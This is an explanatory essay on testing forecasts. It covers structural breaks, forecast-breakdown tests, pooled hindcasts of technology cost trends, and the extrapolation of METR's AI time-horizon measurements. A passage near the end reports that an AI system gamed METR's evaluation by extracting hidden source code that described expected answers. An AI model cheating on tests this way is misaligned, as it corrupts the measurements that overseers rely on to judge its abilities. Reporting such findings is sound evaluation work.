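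If the noise is known, a forecaster who gave a break a 5% chance in advance also scores 4.4 units better in year 6 than one who ruled it out. She loses up to 0.05 units in each year without a break, or about one unit over 20 years. An analyst who adds the break after year 6 keeps her original bad score for that year.

Even an accurate description of past breaks may not improve the next forecast. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted models to monthly British output in 2019 and 2020, a period that included the Covid-19 lockdowns, and forecast output from January 2021 to June 2022. A simple model, which predicts each month's output from the previous month's, fitted the two years very badly. A computer search for breaks then added three one-month corrections and four shifts in level. The new model fitted the past closely,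 but its forecasts were far worse than the simple model's.

Castle and colleagues explain that when a simple model leaves out breaks, its estimates move towards "next month will be like this month", which is a sensible forecast after any shift. The model with corrections may have described the wrong kind of break, since the lockdowns could also have changed how output depended on its own past. Castle and colleagues show that allowing for such changes can improve forecasts markedly, so dating a break afterwards is sometimes useful. But the later forecasts, not the close fit to the lockdown months, showed whether the model had the right kind of break.

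### Testing for a breakdown

Critics can also test whether forecasts have become worse than the model's past fit led people to expect, without first deciding whether a break occurred. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, base such a test on the surprise loss:

surprise loss = loss on the new outcome − average loss on the data used for fitting

The loss is usually the squared error. If the model forecasts as well as it fitted, the surprise losses should average about zero. In the sales example, version 1 had an average squared error of 0.02 over its first five years, measured on the logarithmic scale, and 1.44 in year 6. The surprise loss is therefore 1.42. One such figure isn't enough for the test, which uses the average over n forecasts:

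√n × (average surprise loss) / (estimated standard deviation)

In large samples, a value above 1.645 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level. The estimated standard deviation allows for correlation between losses and depends on whether the forecaster fits her model once, uses a rolling window or refits it to all the data.

Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in a working version of the paper, show that the average surprise loss can be positive because the parameters shifted, the noise increased, or the model was overfitted from the start. In a simple regression, overfitting adds about 2kσ²/m to this average, where k is the number of parameters, m the number of observations used for fitting and σ² the noise variance. With two parameters and 20 observations, that is a fifth of the noise variance. They propose subtracting an estimate of this amount, but the test still gave too many false alarms in simulations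 that fitted the model only once, to 50 observations, and few yearly series are that long.

A breakdown doesn't always mean that the forecaster should change her model. If only the noise has increased, her central forecast may still be the best available, but her ranges are too narrow.

Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to the Phillips curve, which uses unemployment to predict American inflation. Using the data policymakers had at the time, they found strong evidence that forecasts one year ahead had broken down, but little evidence of this at shorter horizons. With revised data and a longer record, they found some evidence of a breakdown one month ahead and none at longer horizons. Anyone testing an old forecast must therefore specify which data they are using.

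This test applies to a finished set of forecasts. A forecaster who wants to detect a break as it happens will test again after each outcome, and with ordinary tests this leads to the false alarms described earlier. If she tests the cumulative record at the 5% level after each of 20 outcomes, she has about a 25% chance of at least one alarm even if nothing has changed.

In 1996 the econometricians Chu, Stinchcombe and White proposed a way to monitor for breaks without this problem. The forecaster starts with a period in which she is confident that no break occurred. She adds up her later forecast errors and raises an alarm only if the sum crosses a boundary. In an ordinary test, the boundary grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, and pure noise eventually crosses it. Chu, Stinchcombe and White let the boundary grow slightly faster, so that the probability of ever crossing it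 by chance stays near 5%. But if a break comes late in the monitoring, the sum may take a long time to cross the boundary, which is far away by then. The bets described earlier offer similar protection if the rival bets that growth has changed.

Neither an alarm nor the absence of one proves whether the parameters have changed. Rossi shows that parameter breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. Suppose that price has a constant effect on growth and the forecaster ignores price. If prices become more volatile, her errors grow even though no parameter has changed. Conversely, a parameter can change while the noise shrinks just enough to keep her errors the same size. Rossi therefore advises forecasters to track performance over time instead of testing the parameters for breaks.

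An overall average can hide such changes. If an economist always forecasts average growth, her errors in booms and recessions may cancel out, and she will look unbiased even though she misses every boom and every recession. Stefan Richter and Ekaterina Smetanina drop the assumption that one model is always best and let the difference in performance between two models vary over time. Researchers usually fit models to the earlier part of a record and compare them on the rest, but the result can depend on where they split the record, according to a summary of the work by Chicago Booth, Smetanina's business school. Richter and Smetanina use the varying difference both to measure which model has done better over the past as a whole and to forecast which is likely to do better next. These can be different models, because one that did badly before a break may do well after it.

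## Small samples: how much one technology trend can tell

Most technologies have only one cost figure a year, so critics usually have few outcomes to test forecasts against. They can still count how many fell outside the forecaster's ranges. If her 80% ranges are well calibrated, each outcome has a 20% chance of falling outside. The chance of two misses out of two is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and the chance of three or more out of five is about 6%.

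The table compares an honest forecaster with an overconfident one, whose 80% ranges really contain only half of the outcomes.

| Result | Probability for the honest forecaster | Probability for the overconfident one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 misses out of 2 | 4% | 25% |
| 3 or more out of 5 | 6% | 50% |
| 5 or more out of 10 | 3% | 62% |
| 8 or more out of 20 | 3% | 87% |

With five outcomes, critics who reject a forecaster after three misses will catch the overconfident one only half the time. Catching a forecaster whose ranges are too wide takes even longer. Even if every outcome falls inside her 80% ranges, critics need 14 in a row before the probability of such a run, assuming the ranges are the right width, drops below 5%.

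### Many forecasts, few tests

These figures assume independent results, but forecasts of a single trend are seldom independent. If a forecaster issues a ten-year forecast every year for 11 years, consecutive forecasts share nine of their ten years, so one unexpected jump in cost can throw off ten forecasts in a row. If the yearly shocks are independent and she knows the true growth rate, the average of her 11 errors is as uncertain as the average of 1.6 independent ones. The IEA's solar projections overlapped in the same way.

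Forecasts for several dates from one fitted curve also amount to few tests, because an error in the curve's growth rate affects every forecast. Suppose a forecaster estimates growth from five yearly changes and gives 80% ranges for 5 and 10 years ahead. In the model described next, the errors in the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.87. The two ranges will both miss about 13% of the time, about three times as often as if the errors were independent.

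### The error of an extrapolated trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of an extrapolated trend should be. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks are independent and normal with standard deviation K. Each shock in a random walk shifts all later costs, whereas sales in the earlier example scattered around a fixed line, so an unusual year had no effect on the next.

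The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes, then extrapolates it for t years. Her error has two parts:

error = t × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of the next t shocks

An average of m independent changes has variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies her mistake about the drift by t, so it adds t²K²/m to the error variance. The t future shocks add tK². They occur after the years she used for the estimate, so the two parts are independent and their variances add up:

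error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

The table gives the resulting standard error as a multiple of K.

| Data used to estimate the drift | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yearly changes | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 20 yearly changes | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| True drift known | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

With five changes and a forecast 20 years ahead, the variance is K² × (20 + 400/5), or 100K², so the standard error is 10K. If the growth rate were known, the standard error would be only 4.5K. Once the forecast distance exceeds the length of the record, most of the error variance comes from estimating the growth rate.

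The forecaster must also estimate K, and five changes give a poor estimate, so she should take her ranges from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Her 80% range then extends 1.53 standard errors on either side of her forecast instead of 1.28.

The price of solar modules shows how wide a properly calculated forecast range can be. Farmer and Lafond estimate that it fell by about 10% a year, with a K of about 0.15 in natural logarithms. Suppose a forecaster gets exactly these values from five yearly changes and forecasts the price 20 years ahead. Her central forecast is a fall of 86%, but her 80% range runs from a fall of almost 99% to a rise of 35%. If the price did not change over those 20 years, most people would say the trend had failed, but the outcome would be inside her range.

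A forecaster who treats the estimated drift as exact can publish a range that looks much more useful, from a fall of 68% to one of 94%. If the random walk is the right model, this 80% range will miss 57% of the time, even if he knows K exactly. Over five independent forecasts, he has a 62% chance of three or more misses, compared with 6% for a forecaster whose ranges allow for uncertainty in the drift. Critics can therefore expose false precision fairly quickly, but when a forecaster with a short record does allow for that uncertainty, his ranges are too wide for one trend to test the model well.

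### Pooling 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond got round this problem by testing one method on many technologies. Most of their data came from the Performance Curve Database, which researchers at the Santa Fe Institute assembled from published records. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, polyester fibre, beer and wind turbines, and kept 53. They wanted to study technologies that improve, so they dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, including nuclear power and crude oil.

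For each technology, they started forecasts from every possible past date. At each date, they estimated the drift and K from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 hindcasts. They chose a short window because it left more years for testing, not because they thought it would give the best forecasts.

An error that would be huge for beer may be ordinary for DNA sequencing, whose cost fell far faster and less evenly. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's estimated K and by √(t + t²/m). If the model is right, the rescaled errors all follow the same Student distribution, regardless of technology or forecast horizon, so they can be pooled.

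Data from a single technology could rarely show whether a forecaster's ranges are the right width. Suppose the true error variance is 1.9 times what she believes, so her 80% ranges miss about 35% of the time. Critics would need about 50 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. If each forecast looks ten years ahead, one technology would take 500 years to supply them. Fifty unrelated technologies could supply them in a decade, once each had enough history for a first estimate.

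The simplest version of the model failed the pooled test. The average squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. The yearly changes suggested why, since an unusually good or bad year tended to lead to another. Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed part of each surprise to carry over:

shock this year = new surprise + θ × last year's surprise

A positive θ makes errors larger in forecasts many years ahead, because a surprise in one direction tends to be followed by another in the same direction. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at almost every horizon from 1 to 20 years. For a forecast 20 years ahead estimated from five yearly changes, this value of θ raises the standard error from 10K to about 13K.

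The 6,391 hindcasts overlap heavily, so an ordinary significance test would have treated them as far more evidence than they are. The record for American milk, which covers 79 years, supplies 1,270 of them, about a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving each technology equal weight did not change the results much. For the significance test they used simulation:

1. They generated artificial cost records with the same lengths, drifts and noise as the real ones, and with a given θ.
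2. They made the same overlapping hindcasts from these records and pooled the rescaled errors.
3. They measured how far the pooled errors departed from the Student distribution, and repeated the process 10,000 times.

With θ = 0.63, the artificial data departed from the Student distribution more than the real data did in 16% to 21% of repetitions, depending on the measure, so the real errors were compatible with the model. With θ = 0.25, this happened in only about 0.1% to 1% of repetitions, and Farmer and Lafond rejected independent shocks even more strongly.

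This success is partly accommodation, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 for reproducing the size of the errors. Averaging the estimates from the individual records gave 0.25, which did not reproduce it. But they could not tune one number separately to each of the 20 distances, and there might have been no value that matched them all. They leave open whether the model has the right form, since they doubt that θ is the same for every technology.

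Farmer and Lafond also varied how much past data their hindcasts used. As they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 yearly changes, the errors shrank roughly as expected if drift and noise stay constant. They acknowledge that some records contain clear structural breaks, but conclude that the breaks were not large or common enough to make the trends useless for forecasting. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than predicted, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

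Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module prices, using 33 yearly changes. They gave about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, when the price was $0.82 per watt. Their central path implies about $0.30 for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that modules typically cost $0.26 that year in 2020 dollars, which is slightly less in the forecast's 2013 dollars. The forecast did well, but its 80% range for 2023 was about $0.12 to $0.77, so almost any fall in price would have been within the range.

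### Time or experience

The assumption that costs fall exponentially with time is a generalized form of Moore's law, which was originally a forecast about the number of transistors on a chip. The main alternative is Wright's law, also called the experience curve, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The choice of law can change a refitted forecast, so researchers have used hindcasts to compare the two.

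Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on annual production did worse over short forecast horizons. Another, proposed by William Nordhaus, who also devised the test of revisions, combined time with cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues judged it overfitted and left it out of the final comparison.

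For all the remaining formulas, the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew roughly linearly with how far ahead the forecast looked, at about 2.5% a year. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas. The technology being forecast is therefore a better guide to how far to trust a forecast than the choice among these formulas.

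Nagy and colleagues confirmed an explanation for the near tie that Sahal had proposed decades earlier. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r and cost falls exponentially at rate s, then cost falls as a power of production, with exponent s/r. Solar modules follow this closely. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that their cost fell at a rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, which matches the exponent the paper estimates directly and implies that costs fall by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. As long as both trends continue, the two laws give the same forecasts, so more data of this kind cannot show which is right.

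Lafond and colleagues extended the error formula to experience curves and tested it on 51 technologies, again with windows of five yearly changes. Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than Moore's law, and their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. The comparison also favours Wright's law because the hindcasts used actual later production, which a forecaster would not have known. However, a forecaster can use Wright's law, but not Moore's, to predict how costs would change if a government paid for more production, provided that production really causes costs to fall.

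Lafond and colleagues also used a simulation to measure the effect of overlapping windows. They made 198,000 hindcasts from 200 artificial technologies with 50 years of data each. The distribution of errors differed slightly from the theory even when they used the true noise variance. The difference disappeared when they instead made one hindcast from each of 198,000 separate short series.

Baumgärtner and Farmer still describe the choice between the two laws as open. Their median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with slower production growth. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty of the forecasts, so even the actual cost in 2050 may not be enough to choose between the laws.

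Baumgärtner and Farmer's analysis of wind power shows another way an extrapolation can fail. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. An analyst who extrapolated total cost would miss this floor, because the costs that do not fall make up a growing share of the total as turbines get cheaper.

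### Models against experts

A forecaster with little data might prefer expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for probabilities or ranges rather than a single figure. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past expert forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with too many outcomes outside the stated ranges.

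Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' cost ranges with ranges from Moore's and Wright's laws. They checked forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies against 2019 costs. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it. For 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower. The models probably did better partly because the formula makes a forecaster account for the uncertainty that comes from a short record, which experts tend not to do.

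Every method underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to structural change across the energy sector, driven by policies, social pressures and markets. Because the six technologies belong to one sector and were all measured in the same year, they count as far fewer than six independent tests of that explanation. The direction of the errors is still informative, because Farmer and Lafond's long-distance forecasts were, if anything, too optimistic. A correction based on their pool would therefore have made the energy forecasts worse.

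Experts can revise their forecasts a great deal after a few years of surprises. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* compared a 2020 survey of wind specialists with one from 2015. The specialists' expected costs for 2050 had dropped by half in those five years, partly because actual costs had already fallen much faster than the earlier group predicted.

### Which technologies are in the pool

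The reliability of a pooled test depends on which technologies are in the sample. Lafond and colleagues took most of their records from published experience curves and acknowledge that the sample is probably strongly biased. Researchers have less reason to publish a curve for a product that never became cheaper, and abandoned products have no later costs to record.

Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies adds to the problem. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, so a forecaster at the forecast origin could not have known which 13 they would discard. The selection harms the error formula less than one might expect, because the formula applies equally to costs that rise or stand still. But it leaves the pool with too little evidence about how often a falling cost stops falling. Farmer and Lafond found the same pattern of errors in random halves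 of the 53 technologies, but each half would have the same selection bias as the whole.

The technologies in the pool also have much in common. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of the 53 as chemicals, and many of those records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, just before the oil crisis raised the price of the industry's main raw material. A change in the price of oil or in demand can affect dozens of chemicals at once. If the errors of the 53 technologies had a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, their average would be as uncertain as that of fewer than nine independent technologies. The simulations generated each technology separately, so they do not account for these shared shocks. The three sets of hindcasts are also not independent confirmations, because they draw largely on the same database.

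Even a representative pool might not tell a forecaster much about a new technology. Pooling requires that all technologies follow the same kind of process and differ only in parameters such as drift and noise. Farmer and Lafond call this a bold assumption, though they think the results support it. In their data, technologies that improve faster also have noisier costs, and the noise, K, is roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A forecaster with only a few years of data could use this relation to check whether her estimate of K is suspiciously small.

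Some researchers assign a new technology to a narrower class. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues. They ask experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing. They then use the range of learning rates, meaning the cost reduction per doubling of production, found among established technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. But three well-known technologies are a small test, and a wide enough range can always produce a high overlap.

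Choosing the right class still does not determine the form of the model. For electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that equally defensible models can give very different projections at the same learning rate. The models differ, for instance, in whether they assume that experience with one type of electrolyser also lowers the cost of another. The formula t + t²/m omits this source of error because it takes the form of the model as given.

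Forecasters still extrapolate single technologies far into the future, sometimes from a starting point chosen after seeing the data. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) projects that the average cost of launching a kilogram into space will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. It assumes that the yearly payload will keep growing by 13.3%, the average since 2010. The paper starts from that year because a test indicated that costs had then begun to fall faster with experience. If payload growth follows a random walk, extrapolating 15 years of data for another 15 years means that half of the error variance comes from estimating the growth rate. The paper also uses averages over 10 and 30 years, which gives some idea of how much the choice matters.

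The pool consists almost entirely of costs and prices. A forecaster can use the same formula to extrapolate another quantity, such as AI capability, where trends also rest on few data points, but would not have the same record of hindcasts to support it.

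## Extrapolated AI capability trends and their changing growth rates

The best-known extrapolated trend in AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person, and tracks how that length grows from one system to the next. In March 2025, METR reported that the length had been doubling about every seven months. Ten months later, it reported that the length had been doubling every three to four months in recent years. Forecasts based on the original rate soon proved too low, so the trend is a good case for examining what a missed forecast disproves.

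### From task results to a trend line

AI systems tend to master a test soon after someone designs it, and scores on a harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR addressed this by putting tasks from three test suites on a single scale, the time they take a human. The shortest tasks take a software developer about a second. The hardest suite consists of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

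Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical review of METR's data, describe the procedure in detail:

1. Software engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it lacked valid times and used an expert's value instead.
2. Each AI system attempts the tasks several times on its own, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
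3. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success p to the human time t.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes 50%.
5. METR plots the logarithms of the horizons against the systems' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

where α and β are numbers that METR estimates for each system. When p is 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6. It then completes 77% of 15-minute tasks but only 23% of 4-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is just 12 minutes. None of these figures describes how long the system itself works, which METR ignores.

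The method uses release dates only in step 5, so it does not force the horizons to grow exponentially. The straight line fitted METR's first data with an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounted for 98% of the variance in the logarithms of the horizons. But horizons vary so widely that R² can be this high even when the errors are sizeable. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 3.5 doublings, an R² of 0.98 still allows typical errors of half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4.

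### Scoring the doubling times

METR's first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by Kwa and colleagues (2025), estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, for which it had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones (*METR Time Horizons*). The new doubling times were 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, but the estimate using all the data since 2019 was still about 196 days. Most of the drop from 207 to 89 days therefore comes from leaving out the early years rather than from the new tasks.

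A critic can score these rates by extrapolating from one measured system to a later one. METR's January table gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, and METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours. A second test extrapolates from Opus 4.6 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released 210 days later.

| Doubling time | February 2026, starting from 60 minutes a year earlier | September 2026, starting from 12 hours in February |
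|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 hours | 24 hours |
| 131 days | 6.2 hours | 36 hours |
| 89 days | 14.8 hours | 62 hours |
| Measured | About 12 hours | About 40 hours |

At the original rate, horizons would have reached only 3.2 hours by February 2026. The horizon METR measured for Opus 4.6 was almost four times that, a difference of 1.9 doublings. An 80% range around the forecast would have had to run from about 50 minutes to 12 hours to include this outcome, and a range that wide also includes no progress at all. Measurement error could explain the miss only if METR had overstated Opus 4.6's horizon almost fourfold relative to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

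The miss is strong evidence against the 207-day doubling time as a forecast for 2025, but little evidence against exponential growth. Growth from 60 minutes to 12 hours in 346 days also fits an exponential curve, with a doubling time of 97 days. That fit isn't evidence for exponential growth either, because some exponential curve passes through any two rising points.

The lower rows in the February column are not forecasts, because METR estimated the 131-day and 89-day rates partly from systems released during that same year and so had already fitted them to much of its growth. METR did have a better forecast on record. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original study noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but this rested on only six data points. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at that pace gives 5 to 14 hours by February 2026,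 a range that contains the measured value. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) repeated that capabilities might be advancing faster than the long-term trend. Critics could credit METR's updating rule with this success only if METR had stated in advance what evidence would make it switch from one rate to the other.

The September column is a fairer test of the January rates, because METR published them before it measured either system. The measured value comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that systems such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours,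 the 131-day rate was nearly right, the 89-day rate was about 50% too high, and the 207-day rate was about 40% too low.

One rounded figure, from a set of tasks that had changed again, is not enough to choose between doubling times of 89 and 131 days, especially because any error in the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 carries over to every forecast in the column. The choice of doubling time still matters for predicting from the trend when a capability will arrive. Starting from a one-hour horizon, AI would reach tasks that take a working month in about four years if the horizon doubles every 207 days, and in less than two years if it doubles every 89 days.

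### A curve that levels off

Growth might also stop being exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted METR's horizons with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂), where σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

The inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest, comes when the horizon reaches half the ceiling, γ. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, which put the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the 15 systems that had been the best of their time, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and got an inflection date of 6 June 2025.

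The answers can differ this much because a sigmoid is almost exponential at first. When x is well below zero, σ(x) is close to eˣ. If horizons initially double every 207 days, the sigmoid is only 12% below the matching exponential 20 months before the inflection, a gap that noise can easily hide. At the inflection, the sigmoid is half the exponential. The data therefore contain little information about the ceiling until growth has begun to slow.

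Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential curve. If the horizons are in minutes, as in METR's tables, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error, whereas METR's line minimises errors in the logarithms. A five-minute error hardly matters for a system with a three-hour horizon but is huge for one with a one-minute horizon, so the last few systems, which have long horizons, determine a fit in minutes.

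Another result from Ge and colleagues confirms that these errors are a poor guide to the form of the trend. They also fitted a more flexible exponential model, which includes the plain exponential as a special case, and its error was 2,874.67. A flexible model cannot truly fit worse than its own special case. This one appears to because they fitted it to success rates on individual tasks but measured its error on horizons in minutes.

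The researchers who fitted the sigmoid acknowledge that it has more parameters than METR's line and that all the errors were measured in-sample, and they describe the comparison as unfair. They also call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show that existing forecasts are fragile rather than provide a rigorous one. They advised checking which curve better predicted later data.

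Later measurements are strong evidence against the fitted sigmoid. The curve passes close to GPT-5, which was released two months after the supposed inflection in June and has a time horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January table. The curve must have been lower than that in June, and its ceiling is twice its June value, so the ceiling is below about seven hours. This conversion is rough because Ge and colleagues used METR's older set of tasks. But Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month their paper appeared, and GPT-6 Astra has reached about 40.

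Ge and colleagues preferred a second model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Reasoning here means training a system to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 systems in September 2024. Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a sigmoid. The fitted inflection points, where growth starts to slow, are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning, so progress should soon level off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

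This model's forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when the original 207-day rate gives a horizon of roughly 5 hours. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so the model's two parts together could at most quadruple the horizon from there, to about 21 hours. By this rough calculation, the second model also failed, because its forecasts, like those of the competing exponential, were too low by February 2026.

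The miss does not rule out a sigmoid, just as METR's miss did not rule out an exponential. An analyst could refit the curve to the newer systems and get a later inflection and a higher ceiling. Hardly any growth so far could contradict the claim that progress will level off eventually. A published ceiling of seven hours was much easier to test, and Ge and colleagues deserve some credit for giving a curve specific enough to be proved wrong.

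They also prove a theorem about a simpler case, in which ability is the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Ability grows exponentially at first, then more slowly each time a component levels off, and eventually hardly at all. Each component's growth can only slow on a logarithmic scale, so this case cannot produce the acceleration METR reported for 2024, whereas the fitted model can because reasoning adds growth when it is introduced.

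### The yardstick is re-estimated too

METR revises its measurements as well as its trend line. The original study used 170 tasks, and the January 2026 version used 228. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the 89-day rate. That is too small to make the original forecast accurate, since it missed by 1.9 doublings, but it could easily change a comparison between two systems released within a few months of each other. A critic therefore has to record the version of the measurements as well as the date of the forecast.

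By May 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Estimating a horizon requires plenty of tasks that are too hard for the system, and few remained.

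Cheating made the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored the system's attempts to exploit the tests. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public system it had tested with the same software. A critic can't learn much about whether a trend has continued from a horizon that depends so much on the scoring rules.

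Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that a task becomes harder for AI systems by the same amount each time the time a human needs for it doubles. They instead fitted a flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 systems. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A system can therefore move from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

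They tested their two models by cross-validation, leaving out about a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks at a time. Both models scored better than an improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures, which combined proper scoring rules with different weightings of the tasks. This shows that their curves describe new tasks better, but it does not test a forecast of next year's systems, because the cross-validation did not involve predicting later systems from earlier ones.

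The correction matters most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from around the time of GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Some of the corrected estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals, while estimates for the strongest systems barely changed. The correction is therefore unlikely to change the score for Opus 4.6 much. It could affect the growth rates since 2023 and 2024 more, because they start from systems in or near the flat stretch, where a large gain in horizon required little gain in ability.

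However, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth looks exponential. Their direct estimates of each system's ability, once rescaled, almost coincide with METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore measure ability well but hours less accurately. This matters when extrapolating to tasks that take a month or a year, because nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising in line with the logarithm of the time humans need.

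The analysis also shows that repeated attempts provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the attempts were independent, a system would get the same result on every run of a task in about 60% of cases, but the actual share was 83%. Counting each run as a separate test therefore gives intervals that are too narrow, as with overlapping forecasts of technology costs.

METR's November update added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but AI systems did worse on tasks where a program could not simply check the answer. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

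Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend in METR's time horizons badly overstates what AI can do in ordinary work. He compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that systems at OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This counts against forecasts that treat METR's horizons as a measure of real work. It is weaker evidence about the growth rate, because each version of METR's test gives every system the same tasks, while employees may give better systems messier work. The comparison of growth rates also covers only a few months at OpenAI.

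### Two claimed accelerations

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch dated the change after seeing data up to December 2025, so any test of the claim should apply the penalty for a break found in hindsight.

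Later scores support the faster growth rate. Epoch gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The best score would have reached 166 by then at 15 points a year, but only about 158 or 159 at 8 points a year. Roughly eight of the 13 months came after the data Epoch had used, so most of the period tests the rate on new data. The result does not show that growth changed abruptly in April 2024 rather than gradually.

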